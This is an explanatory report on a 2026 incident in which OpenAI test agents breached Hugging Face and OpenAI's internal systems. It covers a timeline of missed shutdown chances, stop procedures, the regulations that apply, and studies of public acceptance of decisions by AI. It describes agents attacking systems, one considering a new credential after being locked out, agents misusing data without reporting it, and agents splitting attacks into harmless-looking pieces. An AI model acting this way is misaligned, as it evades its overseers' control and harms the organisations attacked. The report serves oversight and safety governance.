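Two weeks before the attack, people at OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents. The dates below come from METR's report and OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Linked an alert to the agents' activity but advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI | Paused some tests after an outage, then restarted them |
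| 12 July | Unknown | Many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Locked the remaining agents out of its systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Stopped the running tests after a new alert, then blocked the test altogether |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI | Reported all work by this family of models shut down, then stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it |
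| 29 July | OpenAI | Shut down another version of the model that it had since found |

The largest interruption may not have been anyone's decision. METR thinks some outside process ended the agents' runs on 12 July, but doesn't know what it was. The attack then faded, which shows how much it depended on a few organisers.

Hugging Face had authority over its own computers, so it needed nobody's consent to shut the agents out. It didn't yet know whose agents they were, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But only whoever controls a group of agents can stop the whole group. These agents kept running after Hugging Face shut them out, and over the following days they turned to OpenAI's internal network.

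OpenAI had that control, since it owned the experiment and could switch it off without asking the agents. It was less clear who within the company should make the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI has since promised, among other changes, to clarify who may pause or end such activity and who may approve restarting it.

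OpenAI failed to stop the agents early because nobody there had recognised the emergency, not because people respond too slowly. The first agent extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. More agents joined the attack in the hour starting at about 08:00 than in any other, and agents first ran their own commands on the servers at about 16:00. Someone at OpenAI who responded as fast as a typical blockchain keyholder would have had time to stop the agents before most of the attackers joined.

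Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, a run could continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That judgement is made with hindsight, and the next group of agents may misbehave in a way that the monitors don't detect.

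The company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) warns against this general direction. It argues that adding more automated controllers leaves people with less to decide, and that people should keep control of audits. One compromise is to let software stop the agents but let only people restart them. This suits a research test, where a false alarm mostly wastes time and money, better than it suits the payment service.

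Later review has been only partly independent. OpenAI's internal safety group and a safety committee of its foundation's board helped review the investigation and the planned changes. METR's agreement covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or its response, so METR didn't assess the advice of 27 June. METR has called for outside investigators to examine such incidents, including whether agents colluded and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it can't replace a quick decision about whether to restart.

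### A calmer group of agents

In AI Village, a publicly viewable experiment that the organisation Sage has run since 2025, agents from several developers work together under ordinary conditions. Each agent has its own computer, and they pursue shared goals, talk in a group chat and sometimes vote. A vote may settle how the group pursues a goal, but the organisers choose the goals and the hours, and they can change the goal or end the session.

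Even so, the agents have annoyed people. In December 2025, when their goal was to perform random acts of kindness, some sent unsolicited emails to well-known programmers. One recipient, Rob Pike, complained angrily in public, and the organisers told the agents to stop sending them. The agents on OpenAI's board had vetoed an email to a stranger, while those in the Village sent theirs freely because it seemed kind. The difference in harm came largely from each group's goal and how closely people were watching, so we can't infer from the Village that combining agents from different developers makes a group safe.

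### What the rules allow

Few rules deal directly with groups of agents. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main provision on human oversight, Article 14, covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU has postponed these oversight requirements until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published the same month, is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents.

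Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. It recommends running the drill on agents working as a team before giving them access to any system.

| Source | Who may stop the group? | May an agent act alone? | Is later review required? |
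|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People assigned to oversee the system | The Act gives agents no authority of their own, and overseers must be able to override them | For serious incidents, but not for every stop |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, and the businesses and people Claude works for | It may refuse and should tell a human, but should avoid drastic steps | No |
| Singapore's framework | People in the organisation | Within limits set beforehand, with human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | It recommends monitoring and audits |
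| OpenAI's new procedure | Staff who receive an alert, and perhaps later software | It gives agents no role | OpenAI plans to define who approves a restart |
| Stand-down drill | The organisation | The proposal concerns obeying a stop, not starting an action | The drill is itself a check, made in advance |

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or something similar, and that the system halt in a safe state. The safe state may be obvious for one machine, but for the payment service somebody has to decide in advance whether payments continue when all seven agents stop. If payments continue, an attacker can keep draining money, but halting them makes the stop button itself a very broad emergency override.

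The Act may not cover the payment agents, because its high-risk rule on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further, and Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, call it the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of agents interacting. They point out that agents that seem safe individually have carried out cyberattacks by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces.

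Under Anthropic's constitution, if the agents around Claude, including copies of itself, drift towards something harmful or against the wishes of the people they work for, Claude should not go along, and should bring the matter to a human where it can. The dissenters on OpenAI's board did less than this, since they left or objected without telling anyone. Agents can only report a problem if there is somebody to tell, and one agent on the board recognised that the group was misusing data but concluded that it had no way to report it externally. A company that wants agents to report each other has to give them a channel that the other agents can't read or block.

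The constitution also favors refusal over more drastic action, and asks Claude to raise doubts before starting a task if possible, since stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing or never beginning. A payment agent could therefore decline to help block a route, but shouldn't lock out the other six agents because it distrusts them. Favoring refusal limits the unilateralist's curse, since one agent usually changes less by refusing than by acting. It gives less guidance where refusing is itself dangerous, as when the attack is real and only one agent can respond.

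Singapore's approach fits that case better, because it lets an organisation decide beforehand what an agent may do without asking. If the payment service allowed the one-minute block suggested earlier, the agent would be using a power the company had given it, and the company would be answerable if it had set the limit badly.

All of these rules assume that a stop will work, and OpenAI's experience suggests what a drill should look for. The company reported the model family shut down on 23 July and found another version six days later, so the drill needs a complete list of what is running. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent considered getting a new credential and others waited for the service to recover, so a brief pause in activity doesn't show that agents have stopped. Later agents also found the message board and took up the earlier group's methods, which means an organisation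 has to check what the agents left behind as well as whether they have stopped.

### Whether people accept decisions by AI

A stop or a block can follow every rule and still seem illegitimate to the people it affects. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 572 people rated the legitimacy of different ways to divide up the EU's budget. Participants thought existing institutions gave citizens the most say. But they rated the process and results about as highly when politicians had help from an AI system as when politicians decided the way they do now. They liked an AI system deciding alone less than politicians deciding with its help.

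Araujo, Helberger and colleagues (2020) found more favourable views of AI in *In AI we trust?*, a survey experiment with 958 people in the Netherlands. Participants worried about the risks of automated decisions in general, but when they judged specific decisions, they often rated AI as highly as human experts or higher. The two results are compatible, because people may trust a machine to assess a case but still want elected politicians to divide public money, a decision that depends on citizens' values as well as facts.

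Neither experiment tested an emergency. Urgency could make people more tolerant, because a slow human decision may come too late, or less tolerant, because nobody has time to correct a mistake. An experiment could describe the same blocked payment to all participants and vary whether an agent or an employee blocked it, whether waiting would have cost money, and whether a person reviewed the block within the hour. It should also include people whose own rent payment was delayed, since they may judge the block differently from people who only read about it.
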